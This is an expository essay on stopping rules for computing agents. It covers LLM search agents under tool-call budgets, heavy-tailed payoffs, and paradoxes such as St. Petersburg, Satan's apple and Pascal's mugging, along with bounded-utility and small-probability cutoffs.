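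Suppose each hour of computing costs 2 and has a 20% chance of producing a working schedule, which is worth 100. A schedule that doesn't work is worth nothing, and the program can't detect when it has produced a working one. The best plan depends on how much it costs to check whether a schedule works.

| Cost of a check | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check every hour | 90.0 |
| 1 | Check every 2 hours | 86.1 |
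| 5 | Check every 4 hours | 78.0 |
| 10 | Check every 5 hours | 70.3 |
| 12 | Run for 11 hours and never check | 69.4 |

Checks save computing time after a success and prevent the agent from handing over a schedule that doesn't work. If the price of a check is above about 10.6, it outweighs these benefits, and the agent should skip the checks and accept a 9% chance that the final schedule is useless.

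### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation, and judging whether that estimate was worth making takes more. An agent that tried to justify every layer of deliberation with another would never act.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) examines how an agent should divide its resources between reasoning about how to solve a problem and solving it. Planning leaves fewer resources for the solution, but it can make up for this by making the remaining work more effective, so the best share for planning is not always zero.

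In practice, the regress ends at a rule that the agent follows without first asking whether it is worth applying. Hansen and Zilberstein's proof for the one-step rule assumes that applying the rule takes negligible time. With their stopping table, most of the work happens before the program runs, and the agent then only looks up the answer.

Working out a plan of computations makes sense when the same kind of decision comes up often. In the example with estimates of 10 and 8, the two-computation plan gains 0.10 on average if each computation costs 0.1. If working out the plan cost 0.2, an agent would lose by doing it for a single choice, but over 1,000 such choices the cost would be only 0.0002 per decision.

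*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes the general form of a rule for when to keep computing. The state is what the agent believes, and its options are to perform a computation or to stop and act on its beliefs. A policy specifies which computation to perform, or whether to stop, for every possible belief. Designers can solve for the best policy exactly in small problems, or have a program learn a good one in advance.

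Computing an exact policy can take a lot of work. For the choice between a known and an unknown success rate, Hay and colleagues show that the number of steps needed to find the best policy grows with the square of 1/c, where c is the cost of one simulation. If c falls to a tenth of its value, the computation takes about 100 times as many steps. They recommend exact solutions mainly when c is high or the decision is critical. A policy prepared in advance can also be wrong for an unfamiliar problem, and the agent may have no easy way to tell.

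### Choosing the next search under a fixed budget

AI agents that answer questions by searching documents often have a fixed limit on tool calls, such as searches, and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates. If leftover calls and tokens have no other use, the agent needs to decide where the next search will help most and when to commit to an answer, but not whether another search is worth the calls and tokens it uses.

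*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) organises the search as a tree of partial lines of inquiry. The same language model proposes each step and, under a different prompt, scores it. Because models tend to rate their own work too highly, the model scores only how much the last step changed the prospects, from −4 to +4. The program adds this to a running score between 1 and 10. If the step brings no improvement, the model has to try a different approach. If the step helps, the model continues along the same line until the running score reaches 8, and then answers.

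To choose which line to extend, the program raises each line's score to the power 1/r and picks a line with probability proportional to the result, where r is the share of tool calls or of tokens remaining, whichever is smaller. With two lines scored 8 and 4, the better one has a 67% chance of being picked when the budget is full, 80% when half is left and 97% when a fifth is left. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the budget runs out.

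If the program has no answer when its tool calls run out or its remaining tokens fall to 20%, it forces an answer from the highest-scoring line. If it already has an answer, it normally keeps looking for alternatives until the budget runs out, then returns the highest-scoring answer.

Li and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions that require several linked facts. The baseline used the same budget for independent runs and took a majority vote. With five tool calls, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B got 33.8% of answers exactly correct using the tree search and 19.4% using the baseline. The baseline needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the tree search scored 38.6% with five calls, while the baseline scored 28.9% with five and 29.3% with 20.

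Another test, using gpt-oss-20B and ten calls, added the parts of the method one at a time. The baseline scored 26.8%, and a tree that chose lines at random scored 21.5%. Adding the scores raised the tree's result to 30.9%, and adding the budget-dependent exponent raised it to 38.8%. The exponent accounted for about two thirds of the gain over the baseline.

Scoring every step uses tokens, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. At the prices they assume, this adds little to the bill, because searches make up over 90% of the maximum cost per question. They also prove that the program will probably reach an answer, though not necessarily a correct one, if the budget is large enough. This guarantee is of little practical use because the budget it requires can be very large. With ten candidate lines, an exponent of at most 5 and the smallest possible improvement at each useful step, their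 formula requires about 19 million steps for a 95% chance of reaching an answer.

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, keep a similar tree but add a controller outside the model, which chooses between searching, breaking the question into parts and answering. It gives each action a score:

score = max(0, expected progress + structural signals − budget penalty) / cost

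The structural signals include whether a linking fact is missing and whether the search is going in circles. The penalty makes further searching less attractive as the budget shrinks. Extra rules can override the scores, for example to block an answer that has too little support. When the budget is too small for another useful search, the controller forces an answer from the evidence already collected. A final stage can correct the form of the answer, for example by completing a name, without more model calls.

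The score has the form of a value of computation per unit of cost, but the controller doesn't derive it from probabilities. Fang and colleagues set its weights by hand and kept them the same in every experiment.

Their budgets were much tighter than Li and colleagues', and any run that exceeded a limit counted as wrong. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers over the same four question sets with Qwen3-32B. BATS is an earlier system that shows the model how much budget remains and leaves the model to manage it.

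| Limit | BATS | Li and colleagues' tree search | Fang and colleagues' controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 100 tokens | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| 2 calls, 200 tokens | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| 2 calls, 300 tokens | 43% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 calls, 500 tokens | 47% | 41% | 49% |

The controller's large average lead over BATS comes almost entirely from the two smallest budgets. BATS rises from 5% to 43% with only 100 more tokens and no additional searches, so it was probably failing mainly by exceeding the token limit. At the larger budgets, the two perform about equally. The controller's lead over the tree search is more consistent, although results with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, were mixed, and the older systems did better in several comparisons at higher budgets.

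Fang and colleagues also removed parts of the controller one at a time, under the limit of two calls and 300 tokens. Removing the budget penalty lowered the average score the most, but removing any single part lowered it to about the level of the plain tree search. The parts seem to depend on one another, so the experiment provides little evidence that the penalty alone produced the gain.

On two of the question sets, middle budgets sometimes produced better answers than the highest one, which Fang and colleagues attribute to redundant searches and less reliable final answers. An agent can therefore have a reason to stop searching even when using the rest of its budget carries no penalty.

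## Payoffs with no upper limit

If payoffs have no upper limit, the expected gain from one more step can be infinite, or every plan to stop can be worse than a plan to stop later. In either case, an agent can end up continuing forever, even when never stopping is its worst option.

### Searches dominated by rare payoffs

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of heavy tails. If the smallest possible payoff is 1, the chance that a payoff exceeds x is

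1/x^a

where a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent makes extreme payoffs more common. One payoff in 10,000 exceeds 100 when the exponent is 2, and one in 1,000 does when it is 1.5.

Suppose an agent can draw payoffs from this distribution at a cost of c each and keep the best one. Its reservation value z is the level at which the average excess of a payoff over z equals the cost. To find the average excess, add up the chances of exceeding every level above z, which gives z^(1 − a)/(a − 1) if the exponent is above 1. Setting this equal to c and solving for z gives

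z = (1/(c(a − 1)))^(1/(a − 1))

The agent then needs z^a draws on average to find a payoff that large. The table uses a cost of 0.01 per draw.

| Tail exponent | Average payoff of a draw | Reservation value | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 354 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 40,000 | 8 million |
| 1.1 | 11 | 10^30 | 10^33 |
| 1 or less | infinite | none | the agent never stops |

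With an exponent of 2, the agent spends 100 on average to find a payoff averaging 200. With an exponent of 1.5, it spends 80,000 to find one averaging 120,000.

At an exponent of 1 or less, the average excess over any z is infinite, so the agent keeps drawing and never collects a payoff. This is a waste, because an agent that stopped would usually do well. When the exponent is 1, for example, making 1,000 draws costs 10 and gives an even chance of a payoff above 1,400. But the agent can't use expected value to choose how many draws to make, because every fixed number of draws has an infinite expected value.

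The agent usually has to estimate the exponent, and small errors in the estimate have large effects. After 100 draws from a distribution with an exponent of 2, its estimate will typically fall between 1.6 and 2.4. An estimate of 1.6 implies a reservation value of about 5,000 and an average of about 840,000 draws, while an estimate of 2.4 implies a reservation value of about 21 and an average of about 1,500 draws. The agent needs about 1,500 draws to get the estimate within 0.1 of the true value, and its reservation value could still be anywhere from 60 to 190.

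If the agent believes the exponent is 1.5 when it is really 2, it will hold out for 40,000, which will cost it 16 million on average. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will stop at the first payoff above 100 and gain about 290 on average instead of 40,000.

An agent that kept updating its estimate would correct the first mistake long before spending 16 million, but it would still depend on having assumed the right family of distributions.

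### Triple or nothing

An online discussion, *Triple or nothing paradox*, describes a simpler game with the same difficulty. A player starts with $1 and can bet everything she has on a fair coin. Heads triples her money and tails loses it all. After each win she can bet again or leave. Assume she values every dollar equally, however many she has.

Betting once more and then stopping has an expected value of 1.5 times what she holds, so under the one-step rule she always bets. If she plans to leave after N wins, she has a 1/2^N chance of leaving with 3^N dollars, so the plan has an expected value of 1.5^N dollars.

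| Rounds planned | Winnings if every bet succeeds | Chance of leaving with anything | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | 50% | $1.50 |
| 5 | $243 | 3.1% | $7.59 |
| 10 | $59,049 | 0.1% | $57.67 |
| 20 | $3.5 billion | about 1 in a million | $3,325 |

Stopping after 21 rounds is better than stopping after 20, and stopping after 22 is better still. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. There is no best plan, for the same reason that there is no largest whole number. One commenter compares the game to a box that gains one unit of value every hour until somebody opens it, so waiting another hour always adds value, but someone who waits forever gets nothing.

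The equation for the value of continuing also fails. If the best plan were worth k times the player's current money, k would have to equal the larger of 1 and 1.5k, which no finite number does. Discounting later rounds restores a solution only if each round of delay multiplies the value of the winnings by 2/3 or less.

The player can't solve the problem by predicting her own choices either. If she will stop at some later round, betting now is worthwhile. She should therefore stop now only if she would otherwise bet forever. But if she would bet at every later round, she would have the same reason to stop at the next one. Whatever choices she correctly predicts, at least one will be a mistake.

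In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales uses a related point to defend standard decision theory against the charge that it leads agents into foreseeable ruin through a series of bets. An agent certain that it will take every later bet has no reason to take the present one, while an agent that is unsure may take it but does not foresee a certain loss. This answers the charge but does not provide a rule for when the agent should stop betting.

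### The St. Petersburg game

Triple-or-nothing is closely related to the much older St. Petersburg paradox. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in a letter of 1713, and his cousin Daniel discussed the problem in a St. Petersburg journal in 1738 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). In the modern version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on.

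Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and any finite fee seems worth paying. Yet the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. The prizes have a tail exponent of 1, so an agent that could play repeatedly for a small fee and keep only its best prize would never stop.

Past results don't help much in valuing the game. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes how the average prize over many plays starts low, jumps when a huge prize arrives, sinks slowly, and later jumps again, without ever settling. The average is typically around $10 after 1,000 plays and $20 after a million, so an agent that relied on its records would get a modest, believable estimate of the expected prize, which is infinite.

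In the St. Petersburg game the player decides only whether to play, while in triple-or-nothing she also decides when to stop. She can turn the second game into a version of the first by stopping at random. Suppose that before each round she leaves with probability 1/3. Her chances of leaving with $1, $3 and $9 are then 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27, and so on. Each outcome adds a third of a dollar to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite.

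This plan has a higher expected value than betting for any fixed number of rounds, and she leaves with something half the time. But whenever the random result is that she should leave, she would rather bet again, so she needs a way to commit to the plan.

Expected value also can't rank two games whose expected values are both infinite. The encyclopedia gives the example of the Petrograd game, which is obviously better than the St. Petersburg game because it always pays $1 more. Colyvan instead compares two options by the expected difference between their payoffs, which is $1 here. This doesn't help with the heavy-tailed search, because the expected difference between drawing again and stopping is infinite.

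If losses are unlimited too, a game may have no definite expected value. In the Pasadena game, a coin is flipped until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results in order gives about $0.69, but a different order can give any total. Easwaran, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that over a large number of plays fixed in advance, the average is almost certain to be close to $0.69. But if the player can decide after each play whether to quit, she can almost certainly make any profit she likes, whatever the price per play, though she may need enormous credit in the meantime.

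### Satan's apple

Similar problems arise without chance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine Donald Trump arriving in Purgatory, where God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of that day, and of each day after it, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each deal leaves him a day better off on balance, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. An agent that always put off using its results in order to prepare for better ones would make the same mistake.

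Trump fails to consider which later offers he will accept. Arntzenius and colleagues designed a harder case whose victim considers everything. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

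Satan points out that Eve should take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more does no harm. If she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes in the story. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth -10. The whole apple is worth only 1, so by taking all of it Eve ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece. No payoff here is large, so a limit on payoffs would not have prevented her loss.

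Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Satan's reasoning is invalid if Eve chooses all her pieces at once. If there were finitely many possible selections, one would be best, and it would have to include every piece that is always worth taking. But with infinitely many pieces, Eve can improve any finite selection by adding another piece, and taking them all is a disaster. She should choose some large finite selection, even though none is best.

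If she chooses one piece at a time, her decision depends on how she thinks each choice affects the later ones. If she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she should take the first piece and every piece after it. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will have an equally good reason to take the next one.

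Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve can reason perfectly and still be expelled, because she can't bind herself, or commit irrevocably to a future course of action. To make this more believable, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best he can do for Eve is recommend taking piece 37.

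The binding also has to be completely reliable. In a footnote, they credit Jamie Dreier with observing that even a tiny independent chance of a lapse at each piece defeats it. If Eve has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each piece she meant to refuse, then over infinitely many such offers she is certain to take infinitely many pieces.

### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Meacham objects that letting Eve bind herself creates a different decision problem, with extra options. If a theory gives bad advice to someone without those options, the fact that she would have done well with them doesn't defend the theory.

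He accepts that a disaster no rule could avoid does not count against a theory. But he describes a rule, cohesive decision theory, that does avoid Eve's disaster. Under this rule, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start, given its initial beliefs and values. Eve can then take 100 pieces and refuse the rest without any special ability to commit.

Meacham points out some of the rule's drawbacks himself. It permits Eve to stop but does not require her to. It also recommends that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar go there, even if she expects to give in and drink, because the best plan is to go and not drink. A software agent that predicts its own lapses would need a rule that treats them as facts about the situation, and this rule does not.

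Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, describe the general problem as a discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in a series seems reasonable, but the series as a whole leads to an outcome much worse than the outcomes along the way would suggest. In triple-or-nothing, the value of a plan rises without limit as the number of rounds before stopping increases, but a plan that never stops is worth zero.

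Bartha and colleagues ask what this means for money-pump arguments, which try to show that certain preferences are irrational because someone who has them will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Eve can be exploited this way, although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. The researchers examine several solutions, including binding and models of how an agent's beliefs about its own choice change while it deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

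### Good bets that add up to a loss

In 1999, Vann McGee used a similar series to argue against unlimited payoffs. He constructed a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable to an agent but together guarantee a loss. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues present, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.50 |
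| 2 | 4 if on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The series continues in the same way, with every bet worth taking. But no matter when tails comes, the gain on one bet is 1 less than the loss on the next, so an agent that takes them all loses exactly 1. If it takes only the first ten, it has a 1-in-1,024 chance of gaining 3,069 and otherwise nearly always loses 1, for an expected value of almost 2. The next bet cancels the gain on every bet except the last one taken.

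McGee concluded that a rational agent must have an upper limit on how much it values anything. Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, replies that any finite number of these bets has a positive expected value, while the infinite set has a negative one. If the value of the infinite set doesn't follow from the values of its finite parts, an agent can refuse the whole set and still take a large finite number of the bets.

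A commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, objects that Yudkowsky has missed the purpose of the limit. If payoffs have a limit, the expected value of a set of bets always equals the sum of their separate expected values. An agent that judges its bets one at a time therefore gets the right answer, but it may get the wrong one if payoffs have no limit.

Yudkowsky answers that even with a limit on payoffs, there may be no best plan. Suppose no payoff can be worth more than 1, and an agent can exchange 0.50 today for 0.75 tomorrow, then 0.75 for 0.875 the day after, and so on. If it always accepts, it never collects anything. He is right, but a limit makes the problem much less serious. After nine exchanges the agent has over 0.999, so stopping there gives up less than 0.001.

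Arntzenius and colleagues also reject McGee's conclusion. They argue that deals can be favourable individually but unfavourable as a set, as with Eve's pieces, so being open to an infinite Dutch book is not a sign of irrationality. They also imagine infinitely many friends in a line, numbered from zero. Each friend after the first gives the previous one as many dollars as his own number. Everyone ends up a dollar richer, which is no stranger than everyone making a profitable bet against a bookmaker who cannot lose.

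### A sure loss in two decisions

These replies depend on infinitely many decisions or plans. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) constructs a loss that needs only two decisions. Lin, who values every dollar equally, has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game and does not yet know the result. Someone offers to swap it for $100 and a ticket to a separate game of the same kind. Collecting the new ticket will cost Lin $50 in fares, so the trip seems worthwhile.

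On the doorstep, Lin learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, because every prize is finite. She would certainly have been better off staying at home, and no other plan was certain to beat staying at home, so she can't defend her choice by saying that no best plan existed.

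Lin loses money even if she foresees the exchange. In a variant, she will learn the result of her own ticket at a meeting, where she can then pay $100 to exchange it for the other ticket. She knows she will accept, because she will value an unplayed ticket above any result. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have attended, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to violating one principle. If an agent would prefer one option after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer was, it should prefer that option before learning it. Most decision theorists accept this for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons apply equally to questions with infinitely many answers, such as how many flips a game took.

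They also reply to the defence based on binding. If an agent's inability to bind itself excuses Lin, it also excuses equally bad sequences of choices where nothing is infinite, and we lose a standard argument for expected value. They see sticking to a plan that no longer looks best as "giving up", because the agent would follow decision theory only when first choosing the plan.

Their argument also explains why a search with a tail exponent of 1 or less has no reservation value. A St. Petersburg ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so it is worth less than any payoff better than every finite sum. No certain payoff is exactly as good as the ticket, so no fallback would leave an agent indifferent between taking it and continuing the search.

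A limit on the value of payoffs would prevent these losses, but Russell and Isaacs show that a slightly weaker condition is enough. This condition rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last.

### Putting a limit back

Real agents have limited time, and the banks they play against have limited money. An agent can use these limits to decide when to stop, but the answer may depend almost entirely on what the limits are.

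Suppose triple-or-nothing lasts at most 20 rounds. The player should bet in the last round, and therefore in every earlier one. A best plan now exists, but it ruins her in all but about one case in a million. With a limit of 30 rounds, she would play all 30. Similarly, an agent with a fixed number of draws from a distribution with an exponent of 1 or less should use every draw, so whoever sets that number decides when the agent stops.

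The player must also know when the last round is. Suppose the game has a 1% chance of closing after each round, and players keep what they have when it closes. Always betting then has an infinite expected value, even though the game is certain to end eventually. The same is true for any closing chance up to a third. At a closing chance of 50%, the expected value is only three times the stake.

A limit on the bank's funds largely resolves the problem of infinite expected value in the original St. Petersburg game. If the game ends without a prize after n failed flips, its expected value is exactly n dollars. A bank with about $34 million can cover 25 flips, which makes the game worth $25, and a bank with $1.1 trillion can cover 40, which makes it worth $40. Because the value rises so slowly with the bank's funds, the player needs only a rough estimate of them.

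In other games the bank's size matters far more. If the bank has $1.1 trillion and pays nothing when it owes more than that, the best plan in triple-or-nothing is to stop after 25 rounds, with a 1-in-34-million chance of leaving with anything. In the heavy-tailed search with an exponent of 1, suppose the largest possible payoff is B. The average excess over z is then ln(B/z), and setting this equal to the cost gives

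z = B × e^(−c)

At a cost of 0.01, the agent holds out for 99% of the maximum, whether that is a million or a billion, so an agent with only a vague idea of the maximum has almost no basis for deciding when to stop.

The limit also has to be certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hájek and Smithson that any chance of playing a real St. Petersburg game, however small, has infinite expected value. Something similar happens in triple-or-nothing if the player thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the bank's funds are unlimited. Stopping after 25 rounds has an expected value of about $25,000. Planning to play 60 rounds raises it to about $37,000, almost all of it from the one-in-a-million chance, and planning to play 61 raises it further.

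Committing a software agent to a stopping point in advance can be as simple as capping its attempts with a separate program that the agent can't change. The cap prevents an agent that planned for 20 rounds from deciding on a 21st, but it doesn't help choose the number in the first place. When payoffs have no upper limit, Arntzenius and colleagues think decision theory can only rank the possible commitments, with each larger number better than the one before.

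The remaining option is to accept a plan that is good enough. When no best act exists, Meacham allows an agent to choose any act whose expected value is very close to the upper limit or, if there is no limit, above some very large number. This works well for Satan's apple, where Eve gets within 0.001 of the limit by taking ten pieces. In triple-or-nothing, the answer depends on which large number the player picks. If she requires an expected value of at least $1,000, she must plan for 18 rounds and has a 1-in-262,144 chance of leaving with anything. If she requires $1 million, she must plan for 35 rounds, and her chance falls to 1 in 34 billion.

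She can avoid choosing an arbitrary stopping point if she needs a particular sum. If she needs $9, she should stop after two wins, which gives her a 25% chance of getting it. But this works only if she has no use for more than $9, which means her payoffs have an upper limit.

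## Tiny probabilities of very large payoffs

A finite payoff can cause much the same problem as an unlimited one. If an agent thinks a payoff is large enough, even a tiny chance of winning it can outweigh everything else the agent could do.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic to kill an astronomical number of simulated people unless he is given five dollars. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day, by magic, with extra days of happy life. The wallet holds 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected payoff is 100 happy days, which is more than the one day the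 money is worth to him, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

An agent can also keep itself pursuing a long shot by raising its estimate of the payoff as it fails. In the earlier example of a target that might be unattainable, the break-even payoff starts at 6,000 and rises to about 113 million after 100 failures and about 4 trillion after 200. If the agent raised its estimate by a ninth after every failure, it would never stop, because the estimate would grow at least as fast as the odds of success shrank.

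The argument can be made without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals only to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one malaria death, or on speculative research into a new form of computing. The research has a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many happy lives possible.

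Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a version with repeated attempts. Every fifty years, Satan offers to flip a biased coin. Heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of ever seeing heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal maximizes expected value, so he accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Kosonen points out that refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better, which counts against the common defense that maximizing expected value gives the best results in the long run.

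### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of attractive trades can leave someone with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999. After 693 swaps, her chance of surviving has fallen to about half. After 50,000, it is below one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

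Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth, so each seems worth accepting. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any payoff that the agent is sure to get.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then some option with a slightly lower probability is better.
3. Repeat this until the probability is as small as you like.
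4. If A is better than B whenever A is better than something that is better than B, the last option is better than the first.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the second or fourth step. Beckstead and Thomas use "timidity" for rejecting the second step and "recklessness" for accepting the conclusion. Recklessness is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism, the view that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize for which a chance of that probability is better than the sure gain. An agent that rejects the fourth step gives up transitivity, so it might pay for each swap and then pay again to get its first ticket back.

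Timidity can require an agent to reject what looks like a clear improvement. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can change it so that it saves 10,000 lives when it works, except that in 1% of those cases it saves only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. A second change would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. She can make 1,000 such changes in total, each multiplying the main payoff by ten and saving one fewer life in the rare bad case. The final machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who accepts every change must prefer it to the original. A timid agent might hold that no number of lives could make up for the fall from 10% to 9.9%, in which case it must reject at least one of the changes.

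### For and against fanaticism

Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that options should be ranked by expected value. If fanaticism is false, then for some sure gain and some tiny probability, no prize at that probability is better than the sure gain, however large the prize. If a large enough prize at the same probability is better than some smaller sure gain, then multiplying every payoff by the same number can reverse the agent's preference. If instead no prize at that probability is better than any sure gain, however small, then somewhere between that probability and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

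His other main argument concerns events that the agent can't affect. Suppose an agent cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how well things went in ancient Egypt. A sure gain of one life brings the total up to a given level only if it would otherwise fall short by at most one life. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast gain can bring the total up to that level even if it would otherwise fall far short. If the agent's uncertainty about Egypt is spread widely enough, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching any given level. Almost any theory will then recommend the long shot, including theories that would recommend the sure gain if Egypt's history were known. The agent might be certain that it would switch to the sure gain after studying that history, whatever it found.

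It is strange for an agent to know that it will change its mind whatever it learns, but fanatics end up in this position too, because a fanatical agent values a ticket for the St. Petersburg game above every prize the ticket could win, as Lin did in Russell and Isaacs's example. Kosonen shows that the principles behind this argument for fanaticism cannot all be true, and concludes that the debate is unresolved.

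Fanaticism also makes an agent hard to stop once it considers infinite payoffs. A fanatical agent prefers any tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff to a given sure gain, and an infinite payoff is better than a finite one. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any sure finite payoff. Such an agent would keep trying until somebody proved that the infinite payoff was impossible.

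Wilkinson argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, which weakens the common objection that fanaticism seems absurd. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on one with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. This argument gives no positive reason to pay the mugger, but an agent that wants to refuse still needs a rule for when to stop.

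### Limiting how much a payoff can be worth

Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to an agent. If utility has an upper limit, a larger prize eventually adds almost nothing. A simple formula with this property is

u(x) = x / (x + K)

where x is what the agent has and K is the amount that gives half the maximum utility.

Consider triple-or-nothing, in which a fair coin either triples everything the player has or takes it all. She should bet if

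½ × 3x / (3x + K) > x / (x + K)

which simplifies to x < K/3. She therefore quits once she holds a third of K. If K is $1 million and she starts with $1, she stops after 12 wins with $531,441. Her chance of getting that far is 1 in 4,096. If K is only $10, she stops after two wins. Looking one bet ahead is safe because this is the monotone case: her money either grows or disappears, so betting never becomes worthwhile again.

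The formula also gives the lowest probability worth paying for. An agent that has w should never pay c for an attempt whose chance of success is below

c / (w + K)

however large the prize. With K at 10 million and little else to its name, the agent with the possibly unattainable target would give up after about 77 failures. Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet unless w + K came to more than 10 quadrillion happy days.

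A limit therefore produces a stopping rule, but the stopping point depends mostly on K, and an agent with a high K will still accept some very long shots. A limit also causes problems when payoffs are close to it. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. Heads gives 10^10 years of happy life in the first and 10^80 in the second, while tails gives an hour of misery in the first and one second more in the second. If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years of happy life, and the agent should choose the first gamble.

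With bounded utility, an agent's choices can also depend on things it can't influence. If a great deal of good has already happened in distant galaxies, total value may be so close to the limit that helping millions of people adds almost nothing. In another example, historians in a utopia can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. The utopians can either give everyone alive a modest benefit if the past was good, which is almost certain, or benefit a few people only if it was terrible. The second option may be better, because there is much room for improvement only if the past was terrible. An agent that avoids long shots at very large payoffs can therefore still take a long shot at helping a few people.

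These objections matter most when the payoff is valuable in itself, as lives are. Wilkinson accepts that the hundredth dollar can be worth less than the first. An agent that looks for bugs or trades on its owner's behalf is mostly pursuing money or convenience, so a limit seems reasonable. The owner can set K at the sum beyond which more money would make no practical difference.

### Ignoring small probabilities

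Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Several later writers proposed cutoffs, some of which Kosonen reports. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The table shows when each cutoff would stop the agent whose target may be unattainable.

| Proposed by | Ignore chances below | Failures before the agent stops, however large the prize |
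|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 66 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 91 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 313 |

Under any of the three cutoffs, Pascal would keep his wallet. But the cutoffs cause a problem for an agent that can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 10 million. Under Buffon's cutoff, the agent ignores that chance and never starts. Yet a plan of up to a million attempts has a 63% chance of success and an expected net value of about 5.7 million. To avoid this problem, the agent has to apply the cutoff to whole plans rather than to single attempts.

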